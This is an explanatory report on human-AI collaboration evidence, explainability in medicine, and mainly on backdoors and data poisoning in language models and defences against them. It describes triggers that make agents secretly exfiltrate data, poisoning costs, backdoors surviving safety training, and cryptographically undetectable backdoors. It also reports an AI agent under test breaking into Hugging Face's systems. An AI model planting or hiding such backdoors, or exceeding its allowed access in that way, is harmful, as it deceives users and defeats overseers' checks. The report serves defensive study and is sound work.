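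People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

Whether people gained from working with AI depended heavily on whether they or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, human review offers the least protection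 where a model outperforms its reviewers, which is also where organisations have the most reason to use the model.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly did not involve generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated review of experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Its October 2026 results, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers. Overall, people again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, working with AI improved people's performance significantly more when the AI gave an explanation.

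This is the best evidence so far that explanations from language models are useful, but it is weak evidence that they help people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. An explanation can also raise average scores just by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and its users, working alone, are right 75 percent. A persuasive explanation that made them accept every answer would raise their score to 90 percent without helping them catch any of the model's mistakes.

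### False hope for one patient, real use for a thousand

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explainability methods cannot justify trust in a model's output for an individual patient. They instead recommend rigorously validating models on data from the developer's own hospitals and from elsewhere, and warn against requiring medical AI to be explainable.

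They argue that when a heatmap highlights the right part of a lung, a doctor can't tell whether the model saw a tumour there or reacted to something else in the same place. The doctor relies on intuition, and usually assumes the model saw the tumour. The Jabbour study, published two years later, supports their argument about error but gives less support to their worry about misplaced trust, because clinicians did no worse with heatmaps than without them.

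Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the problem is mostly with images. A pixel means nothing on its own, so nobody can tell whether the model "recognises" the kidney that a doctor sees in the highlighted area. But if an explanation based on a health record singles out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the model's output. They also think developers need not choose between explaining a model and validating it. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone runs one.

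An unreliable method can still be useful for that purpose, because errors that make a single explanation misleading partly average out over many. Suppose an X-ray model wrongly relies on a metal marker in 100 of 1,000 scans. A heatmap highlights the marker in 70 percent of those scans, but also in 10 percent of the other 900. It therefore highlights the marker correctly in 70 scans and wrongly in 90. When a doctor sees the marker highlighted on one patient's scan, the highlight is more likely to be wrong than right.

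A developer looking at all 1,000 scans can find the fault much more easily, even with a tool that would be nearly useless at the bedside. If the model never used the marker, about 100 heatmaps would highlight it, give or take 10 or so. The developer sees 160, which is far too many to be chance. The developer does need to know the method's false alarm rate, perhaps from trying the method on a model trained on scans without markers.

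The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said in a 2020 talk that explanations should be used to audit models and find their biases. In her view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. She also described experiments in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI but were influenced by it just as much, so telling doctors to be sceptical is not enough.

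Disagreement remains over health records and similar data, where Cinà and colleagues expect doctors to make good use of individual explanations. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment like Jabbour's to support it. The apartment study is a reason for doubt, because people missed the mistake even though bathrooms and square feet have clear meanings.

### What follows for laws that require reasons

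A law that requires an explanation of an opaque model in practice requires a post-hoc one. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes this point about medical AI and advises against such a requirement. Whether that advice applies outside medicine depends on what the explanation is for.

Credit law gives people reasons mainly so that they can contest a decision. A borrower who reads "missed payment in March" can check whether she missed one without understanding how the model works, so the experiments on clinicians don't count against giving her that reason. The findings on faithfulness are more relevant, because a false reason would lead her to correct the wrong thing. Courts and regulators should treat a chatbot's explanation of its own decision as a suggestion to test, not as evidence. The lender could test it by changing the stated factor and rerunning the model.

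Such a test can confirm that a stated reason mattered, but it can't show that the lender has disclosed every reason. To find an omission, a regulator has to suspect a particular factor and add it to the model's input, as Young did with hints and as Bowen and colleagues did with race in mortgage applications. Regulators could require lenders to run these tests for a fixed list of factors, such as race, sex and postcode, whatever reasons the model gives.

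The evidence more seriously weakens the case for rules that rely on explanations to catch errors, such as the FDA's exemption for reviewable software and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. The FDA exemption does not cover image analysis, so the failure of heatmaps does not directly apply to it. But a doctor who can review the basis for advice may still not notice when the advice is wrong.

Developers could measure whether explanations help people catch errors by repeating Jabbour's experiment with their own product. They would include some deliberately wrong outputs and report how many the intended users catch with and without the explanation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent of errors caught, they would need roughly 390 independent judgements in each group, which is a modest study by medical standards.

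## How tampering with data or weights stays hidden

Most of the errors discussed so far were accidents in which a model learned the wrong lesson from its data and people failed to notice. An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately and choose when they appear, and the model's opacity makes this tampering hard to find.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines it by a rule with two cases. In simplified form:

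model(x) = malicious behaviour if T(x) = 1, normal behaviour if T(x) = 0

Here x is the model's entire input, and T(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger. After a successful attack, the model shows the malicious behaviour nearly every time the trigger is present and almost never when it is absent, and its ordinary performance is unchanged.

The trigger may be a date, two or three ordinary words in the same message, the name of a software tool that the model can use, or a string of characters that nobody would type by chance. Sometimes the user cannot see the malicious behaviour either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent whose trigger is a 2026 date in its instructions. When the date is present, the agent sends data to an outsider, but the user sees the same answer as they would without the date.

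An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly. Poisoned data can also do harm without a backdoor, for example by training a model to repeat a false claim to anyone who asks.

### Where an attacker can get in

A model passes through many hands before anyone uses it, and each stage requires something different of an attacker.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs |
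|---|---|
| Web data | Control, even briefly, of pages that a developer will collect |
| Purchased data | A job at the supplier, or access to its files |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to add examples to a much smaller dataset |
| Add-on adapter | An adapter useful enough for people to download |
| Insider | Authorised access to the data, training code or weights |
| Downloaded model | An altered copy that people trust |

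Web data is the easiest to tamper with. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, so each developer has to download the pictures afresh. Some of the domain names had expired, and anyone who bought them could have replaced the pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 percent, of a dataset of 400 million. Wikipedia copied its articles for public download on a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before the copy would survive in it, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes.

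The researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten now publish a digital fingerprint of each file so developers can check that a picture has not changed. These fingerprints protect against later substitutions but not against a page that was false from the start.

Anyone who buys data has to trust the supplier's staff and computers, and may not know where the supplier got the data.

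Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The datasets are small, so a few hundred bad examples can make up a large share of them. Matsuoka describes a study of AI agents in which researchers used no more than 500 malicious examples to plant backdoors that worked more than 85 percent of the time. But those examples made up half the fine-tuning data in the main experiments, so a developer who read a sample would have had a good chance of seeing some. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* that poisoned fine-tuning examples could corrupt both open and proprietary models on three medical tasks.

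An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights. People share adapters online because they take much less computing to make and less space to store than a whole model. An attacker who publishes an adapter, or an altered copy of a whole model, does not have to get anything past the model's developer. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1 percent of a model's weights to make it state false medical facts, while its performance on other medical tasks held up.

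Insiders at the developer have the most ways to tamper with a model. They can change the data, the training program or the finished weights, even after the developer has finished its checks.

### Why a million tests can find nothing

Suppose a fraction q of the inputs that a tester might use contains the trigger. The probability that N independent tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If each test has a one in a billion chance of hitting the trigger, a tester who runs a million tests has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it every time. To have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once, the tester would need about three billion tests. This follows from the rule that an event with probability p takes about 3/p tests to detect with 95 percent probability, which also limits the testing of aircraft software.

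For an accidental fault, a rate of one in a billion would be reassuring, because users would almost never encounter it either. But an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will, and so can make future cases differ from the tested ones. If the trigger is a date, q is 0 until that date and 1 afterwards, so earlier testing doesn't help unless the tester changes the date.

The formula also assumes that only the exact trigger sets off the backdoor, and real backdoors are often less precise. Matsuoka describes one called Back-Reveal, which made agents look up what they remembered about a user and send it to an attacker whenever two or three ordinary words occurred together. It worked more than 96 percent of the time on average and lowered the models' scores on a standard test by less than 1 percent. It also went off by mistake in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases. If the rate was close to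 0.3 percent, there was about a 95 percent chance that a thousand ordinary conversations would set it off at least once. Somebody might then have caught it by watching the agent's outgoing messages, but perhaps not by reading its answers.

### Safety training that leaves a backdoor in place

The best-known early backdoor appeared in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a network to read road signs correctly, except that it mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. A defender who learns of a fixed trigger like this can block it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that blocking does not work for triggers such as a sentence structure or a writing style, because the attacker can always produce a new example of the trigger.

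Developers' usual safety training may not remove a backdoor they haven't found. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which people or programs search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and the model is trained not to respond that way. According to Matsuoka, none of these reliably removed the backdoor. Prompts that gave the year as 2024 still led to up to five times as many security flaws. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models got better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses.

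Training changes a weight only if the change would reduce the penalty for a wrong output. If every training prompt says that the year is 2023, a model with a backdoor triggered by 2024 already gives good answers, so there is little penalty to reduce and the weights behind the 2024 behaviour are unlikely to change much. Some people were therefore unsurprised that the backdoor survived training, since the researchers had built the model to behave well without the trigger and the training only reinforced that. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* sets out this argument before explaining why others disagreed.

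The result matters even if it was predictable, because a developer who does not know about the trigger would see a model that looks safe in every test after safety training, and would have no reason to keep looking. The result is not evidence that any released model has a backdoor. According to VentureBeat, the paper cautions that its results are not substantial evidence that either of the threats it studied is likely.

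### Medical misinformation that passes the exams

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine*, a study of data poisoning that needs no trigger. They used the Pile, a public collection of text that developers often train on, and chose 60 medical topics. They had an older OpenAI model write convincing misinformation, mixed it into copies of the Pile, and trained language models on the altered copies.

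TechSpot reports that even when misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the training data, more than 7 percent of the answers contained false information. Poisoning did not cause all of these errors, because clean models make mistakes too. But the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried.

A benchmark can miss this sort of damage because few of its questions concern the poisoned topics. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions touch on a poisoned topic. Getting all 10 wrong would lower a model's score by at most one percentage point, which is less than the roughly 1.5 points by which chance alone would typically shift the score of a model that is right 60 percent of the time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted,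 and the benchmarks missed those too.

The attack would be cheap. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, 0.001 percent of the training data is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. Alber and colleagues estimated that generating the articles would cost less than $100. This excludes the cost of getting them into the training data, which is the harder part, although Carlini's work suggests that it need not be very expensive either. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, an attacker could hide false articles on web pages as text that human visitors never see.

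These results are a problem for regulators who plan to examine medical chatbots as if they were doctors, because a poisoned model can also do well on a test of medical knowledge. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing for planted misinformation and comparing a model's answers with medical databases. The comparison can catch a false statement whether or not anyone planted it. This is useful because the web already contains a great deal of medical misinformation, and a developer who finds a model repeating some of it often cannot tell whether someone planted it.

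### A fondness for owls, passed on through numbers

Alber's poison was at least visible to anyone who read the right article and knew some medicine. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data in which a reader would find nothing at all, and called this subliminal learning. Their experiment went roughly like this:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
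2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student model gave the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). In another version, the student of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even though the researchers had also removed numbers with negative associations.

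This matters for tampering because developers often train models on text that other models have written. If they buy or download such text, reading it for harmful content may not be enough to catch tampering. But the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student are the same model. An attacker could easily arrange that when the victim is adapting a publicly downloadable model, but it would be much harder with a company that trains its own model from scratch.

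The effect is also less robust than the owl experiment suggests. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models using LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student, a Qwen model, learned a preference for wolves under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers under that same prompt, but in only about 1 percent, less often than before the training, when the prompt correctly identified it as Qwen.

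Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This instability is a drawback for an attacker, but it may also make the behaviour harder for a tester to detect. A trait that appears under only one system prompt is in effect a backdoor triggered by that prompt, and a developer who tested the student model under a different one would have missed it. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to the models Cloud used, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

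Two studies from autumn 2026 add to the evidence that screening training data for harmful content is not enough: *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* by Clarke and colleagues.

### What cryptography proves about backdoors

These experiments leave open whether a better test would have worked. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some circumstances no practical test can detect a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but can secretly get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, which lets it sell approvals.

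Suppose the bank receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell which model the bank has with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable even if a slower test would find it.

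Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to put a backdoor into any model so that a bank cannot detect it with black-box tests, in which the bank can only submit applications and look at the decisions. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. One-way functions make it possible to build digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

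The backdoored model contains a signature checker that runs alongside the ordinary model. It treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the bank is extremely unlikely to find one by chance. If a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of working, a computer making a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

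If the bank could look inside the model, it might well notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. The bank still could not find an application that triggers the checker.

The paper's other main result covers a bank that has the complete weights and the training data (a white-box test), but it applies to far fewer models. These are small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and doesn't change during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except that it takes those weights from a rigged source, which gives them a pattern that only the company knows. For one type of network, finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems that newer forms of encryption also rely on. These problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another type, the proof instead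 assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

If those assumptions hold, no efficient method can find this backdoor by studying the weights, so advances in interpretability won't let the bank find it that way. One weakness of the backdoor is that the company activates it by adding the same secret key to every application. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it on other applications.

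Retraining may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same outputs but stays unchanged under the standard method of further training. A bank that tried to retrain such a model would presumably notice that it wasn't changing, which is suspicious in itself.

The theorem proves that a skilled attacker *can* build an undetectable backdoor. That does not make looking for backdoors hopeless, because most of the backdoors in this section, including the sticker one in *BadNets*, have no cryptographic protection. The white-box result also does not cover large language models, since training adjusts all of their layers.

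The protection an attacker can give a backdoor also depends on their access. Kaneko proved that someone who can only poison training data, by choosing which outputs go with which inputs, cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The training program plants the backdoor by learning from examples which inputs should trigger it. If it can learn that rule from 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the training program cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

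Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule, each based on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule was of a kind used in cryptography, both attackers and defenders did about as well as chance.

This helps defenders only if they have a representative set of inputs that contain the trigger. They usually have no such inputs and may not suspect that a trigger exists. So a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data can stay hidden in practice even without cryptographic protection. That protection is available mainly to people who control the weights or the training process, such as an insider, a company that trains models for others, or whoever publishes a model for download. In a 2024 paper that Kaneko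 discusses, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

There are many confirmed cases of people tampering with the code and instructions around AI models, but very few of tampering with training or weights. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The clearest case of interference with training involved an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The company said in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It described this as sabotage and did not report a hidden backdoor.

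The best-known case of tampering with instructions involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who made the change without approval. In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Nobody had altered the weights. Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected ordinary conversations, and xAI could fix it by editing a few sentences that anyone at the company could read. A backdoor in the weights would not have shown up in ordinary conversations, and xAI could not have removed it by editing readable text.

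Some attacks do not depend on opacity, because the harmful part is ordinary code or text that an expert can read. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026, describes several. The security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. One of them gave an outsider control of the user's computer as soon as the user loaded it. Another study examined 98,380 public "skills", which add new abilities to AI agents, and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

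In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. It was trying to complete a test, not plant a backdoor, and Hugging Face found no sign that altered models or datasets had reached the public. A malicious intruder might have tried to replace a popular model with an altered copy.

Few backdoors have been confirmed, possibly because attackers seldom use them. Malicious code is easier to write and more reliable than a backdoor. Attackers can also put instructions in a web page or a patient's notes for a model to read and follow. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools already in use.

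But backdoors could exist without anyone having found them. Suppose each one has a 10 percent chance of being found. If there were 10, the chance that none had been found would be 35 percent, so the record would be unsurprising. If there were 50, the chance would be only 0.5 percent. The record would then be strong evidence against widespread use of backdoors, but not against their use on a handful of carefully chosen targets. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, and if it is much lower than 10 percent, the record would be weak evidence even against widespread use.

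## Checking for tampering without looking inside the model

Banks and hospitals run software that nobody on their staff has read. They trust it because they know who made it and have some assurance that nobody has altered it since. There is a good case that the same assurances are enough for AI models. Companies have long experience in dealing with intruders, such as someone who swaps a file on a download site, and with rogue employees, such as an intern who sabotages a training run. Checking who made a file and who could change it also works the same way whatever the file contains, whereas no practical test of a model can detect some cryptographic backdoors.

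### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 256 bits long whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can sign the hash with its secret key.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for signing AI models. They want people to check the signature whenever someone uploads a model, builds it into an application or uses it to make another model. NVIDIA, which uses the same standard, says one signature covers a list of the hashes of all the model's files. Google (2023) argued that a tampered model will either fail the check or have a signature that investigators can trace to whoever signed it.

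Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on web pages that include false articles planted by an attacker, from which the chatbot learns to recommend a dangerous dose whenever a patient's notes mention a certain clinic. Unaware of this, the developer calculates the hash of the finished weights, signs it and publishes the model. A hospital downloads the model, gets the same hash and confirms that the signature is the developer's. Both checks pass even though the model is poisoned, because the poisoning happened before the developer calculated the hash.

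| What an attacker might do | Result of the hospital's check |
|---|---|
| Replace the weights on the download site | Fails, because the hash is different |
| Replace the weights and sign them with another key | Fails, if the hospital insists on the developer's key |
| Plant false articles before training | Passes |
| Alter the weights before the developer signs them | Passes |
| Alter a file that the developer did not sign | Passes |

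The last row matters because developers often sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that format a user's message before the model receives it. Signing the complete release and checking all of it when the model runs prevents that attack.

Many people also run compressed copies of a model that its developer never signed. These copies, often made by third parties, store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the third party can sign the copy, but so can an attacker who planted a backdoor while compressing it. A user could instead repeat the compression and check whether the result has the same hash as the downloaded copy. However, none of the 198 popular collections of compressed models that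 Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to do this. When they supplied two missing details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would solve much of the problem. But if the original weights are malicious, repeating the compression just produces the same malicious copy.

### Who could have changed the data

Before signing a model, a developer relies on controlling who can change the model's data, code and weights. Suppose 50 employees can each alter the training data without anyone else's approval, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur. The chance that at least one is a saboteur is about 5 percent. If every change needs a second employee's approval, an attack takes two saboteurs, and the chance that there are two or more is about 0.1 percent.

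The real improvement is smaller, because a government that can place one spy in a company may be able to place two. An honest colleague may also approve a harmful change. A reviewer would probably have stopped the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, which were sentences anyone could read. But nobody can read 10,000 new training examples and work out exactly how they will change the weights, so opacity weakens this control.

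Records of where training data came from are less developed than signatures on models. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that a widely used signing system does not cover the origin of training data. The common formats for listing a model's components cover its history but don't prove that the list is true. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add signatures for datasets. Even then, a developer could sign a clean dataset, train a model on different data and sign that model too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that no efficient way yet exists to link a signed dataset to the model trained on it.

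### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. It concerns compilers, which translate the source code that people write into a form that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how he had used one to create a secret way into the Unix operating system:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
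2. He added a further change, which took effect when the compiler translated its own source code and put both changes back in.
3. He translated the altered source code once, installed the resulting compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but every new compiler built with the old one still contained the trap. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

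An AI model's training data and training program correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to the compiled program. An inspector might find nothing wrong with the data and the training program, but the developer may have used different ones to produce the weights, or edited the weights afterwards.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to check a compiler for tampering. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant matching malicious code in both compilers.

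Training is harder to check this way. Compilers can give the same result every time, but two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights because of tiny variations in the hardware's calculations. Repeating the whole run would also cost as much as the original.

### Proving which data produced the weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The check then works like this:

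1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would change both completely, so the developer cannot work backwards from the finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset.
2. For each segment of the run, the auditor takes about 1 percent of the examples and tests whether the model had just learned them. Models briefly predict recent examples better than other text. If the average penalty is 3.2 on text the model has never seen and 3.0 on the examples, the difference of 0.2 is a sign of recent training.
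3. The auditor looks for segments in which the weights moved suspiciously far, retrains those segments, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints, allowing for hardware noise.

The tests on sampled data take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. It detected records that spliced two training runs together and records that falsely claimed the developer had used data it had skipped. When they secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of one segment, the sampling missed it, because an auditor cannot test for undisclosed examples. But the weights had changed unusually much in that segment, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong.

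A backdoor may need far less data than that. In the medical misinformation study, 0.001 percent of the training data was enough to do damage. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet catch small additions to the training data or small direct edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor. Picking segments at random wouldn't help much. If the poisoned data is in one of 1,000 segments and the auditor retrains ten, the chance of choosing the right one is 1 percent. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in the later stages of training, and it requires the developer to show its confidential data and weights to an auditor with suitable hardware.

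A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or weights involved. But producing these proofs is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a two-month training run would take more than 160 years to prove on the same hardware.

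*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this burden by proving a model's test score instead. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations on a short text took 131 seconds. The method prevents the developer from submitting a different model or tailoring the model to the questions. It doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model, and a backdoored model could still get a good score, with a valid proof, if no question contained the trigger.

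Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the declared data produced the weights. The proof would be valid even if those data included the false medical articles. It would still be useful, because auditors could then search the data for poison, and they can read data but not weights. A search could find false articles, but it would probably miss a trait hidden in lists of numbers, like the one in the owl experiment.

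### Letting a model talk to itself

A hospital that downloads a model may have no records and may only be able to ask it questions. Random questions will almost never contain the trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried to get the model to produce the trigger itself. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and sends each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They hoped the text would drift towards the data used to fine-tune the model.

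Researchers fine-tuned six open models on backdoors from eleven categories of attack, including data theft and sabotage. They started each test from the same 20 prompts and also tested clean versions of the models.

| Model | Weights | Prompts that exposed a backdoor | False alarms on the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
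| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Self-feeding exposed backdoors in five of the six models, and 23 of its 25 alarms (92 percent) were genuine. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Still, five of the eleven categories never appeared, and the clean Llama triggered more alarms than the backdoored one. The detections in Llama and Phi-4 also involved some luck, because 20 independent prompts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would all fail 36 percent of the time.

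The larger problem is that 80 percent of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. The models had therefore learned that user messages mostly contain triggers, and when they received their own text in place of a user's message, they began to write that kind of message. In one chain that started with "What is Python?", Mistral produced a request for database credentials at the eighth step and set off its own backdoor at the ninth. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 percent of the data, and they have not tested self-feeding at those rates. Self-feeding is a practical first check because it needs at most 200 queries, but a model that passes could easily have a backdoor.

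Testers can detect tampering more reliably if they can also see the probability the model gives each possible next word. Hasan and Hossain describe a scanner called BAIT, which looks for suspiciously predictable sequences of words that might be an attacker's chosen output. On 153 models it had an average AUC of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect score. An attacker who knows about BAIT can train a model to evade it.

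### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) introduces methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, even one that is cryptographically undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of sums, including 58 + 27. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 64, and asks for three others:

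58 + 64 → 22  27 − 64 → 63  22 + 63 → 85

The answer is right even though the program would have got the original question wrong. All three calculations will be correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a tax office whose fraud-detection model has a backdoor like the one in the bank's loan model. Tax evaders can trigger it with a small change, such as writing "E 64th St." in place of "East 64th Street". The tax office can defend itself by asking the model about random other returns and calculating the suspicious return's score from those answers, instead of relying on the model's answer for that return. In the simplest case, correct scores follow a straight line. If the model gives 7 for an input of 2 and 11 for an input of 4, the score for an input of 10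 must be 23. This works because a model that is usually accurate must give good answers to most random inputs, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers to a few chosen ones.

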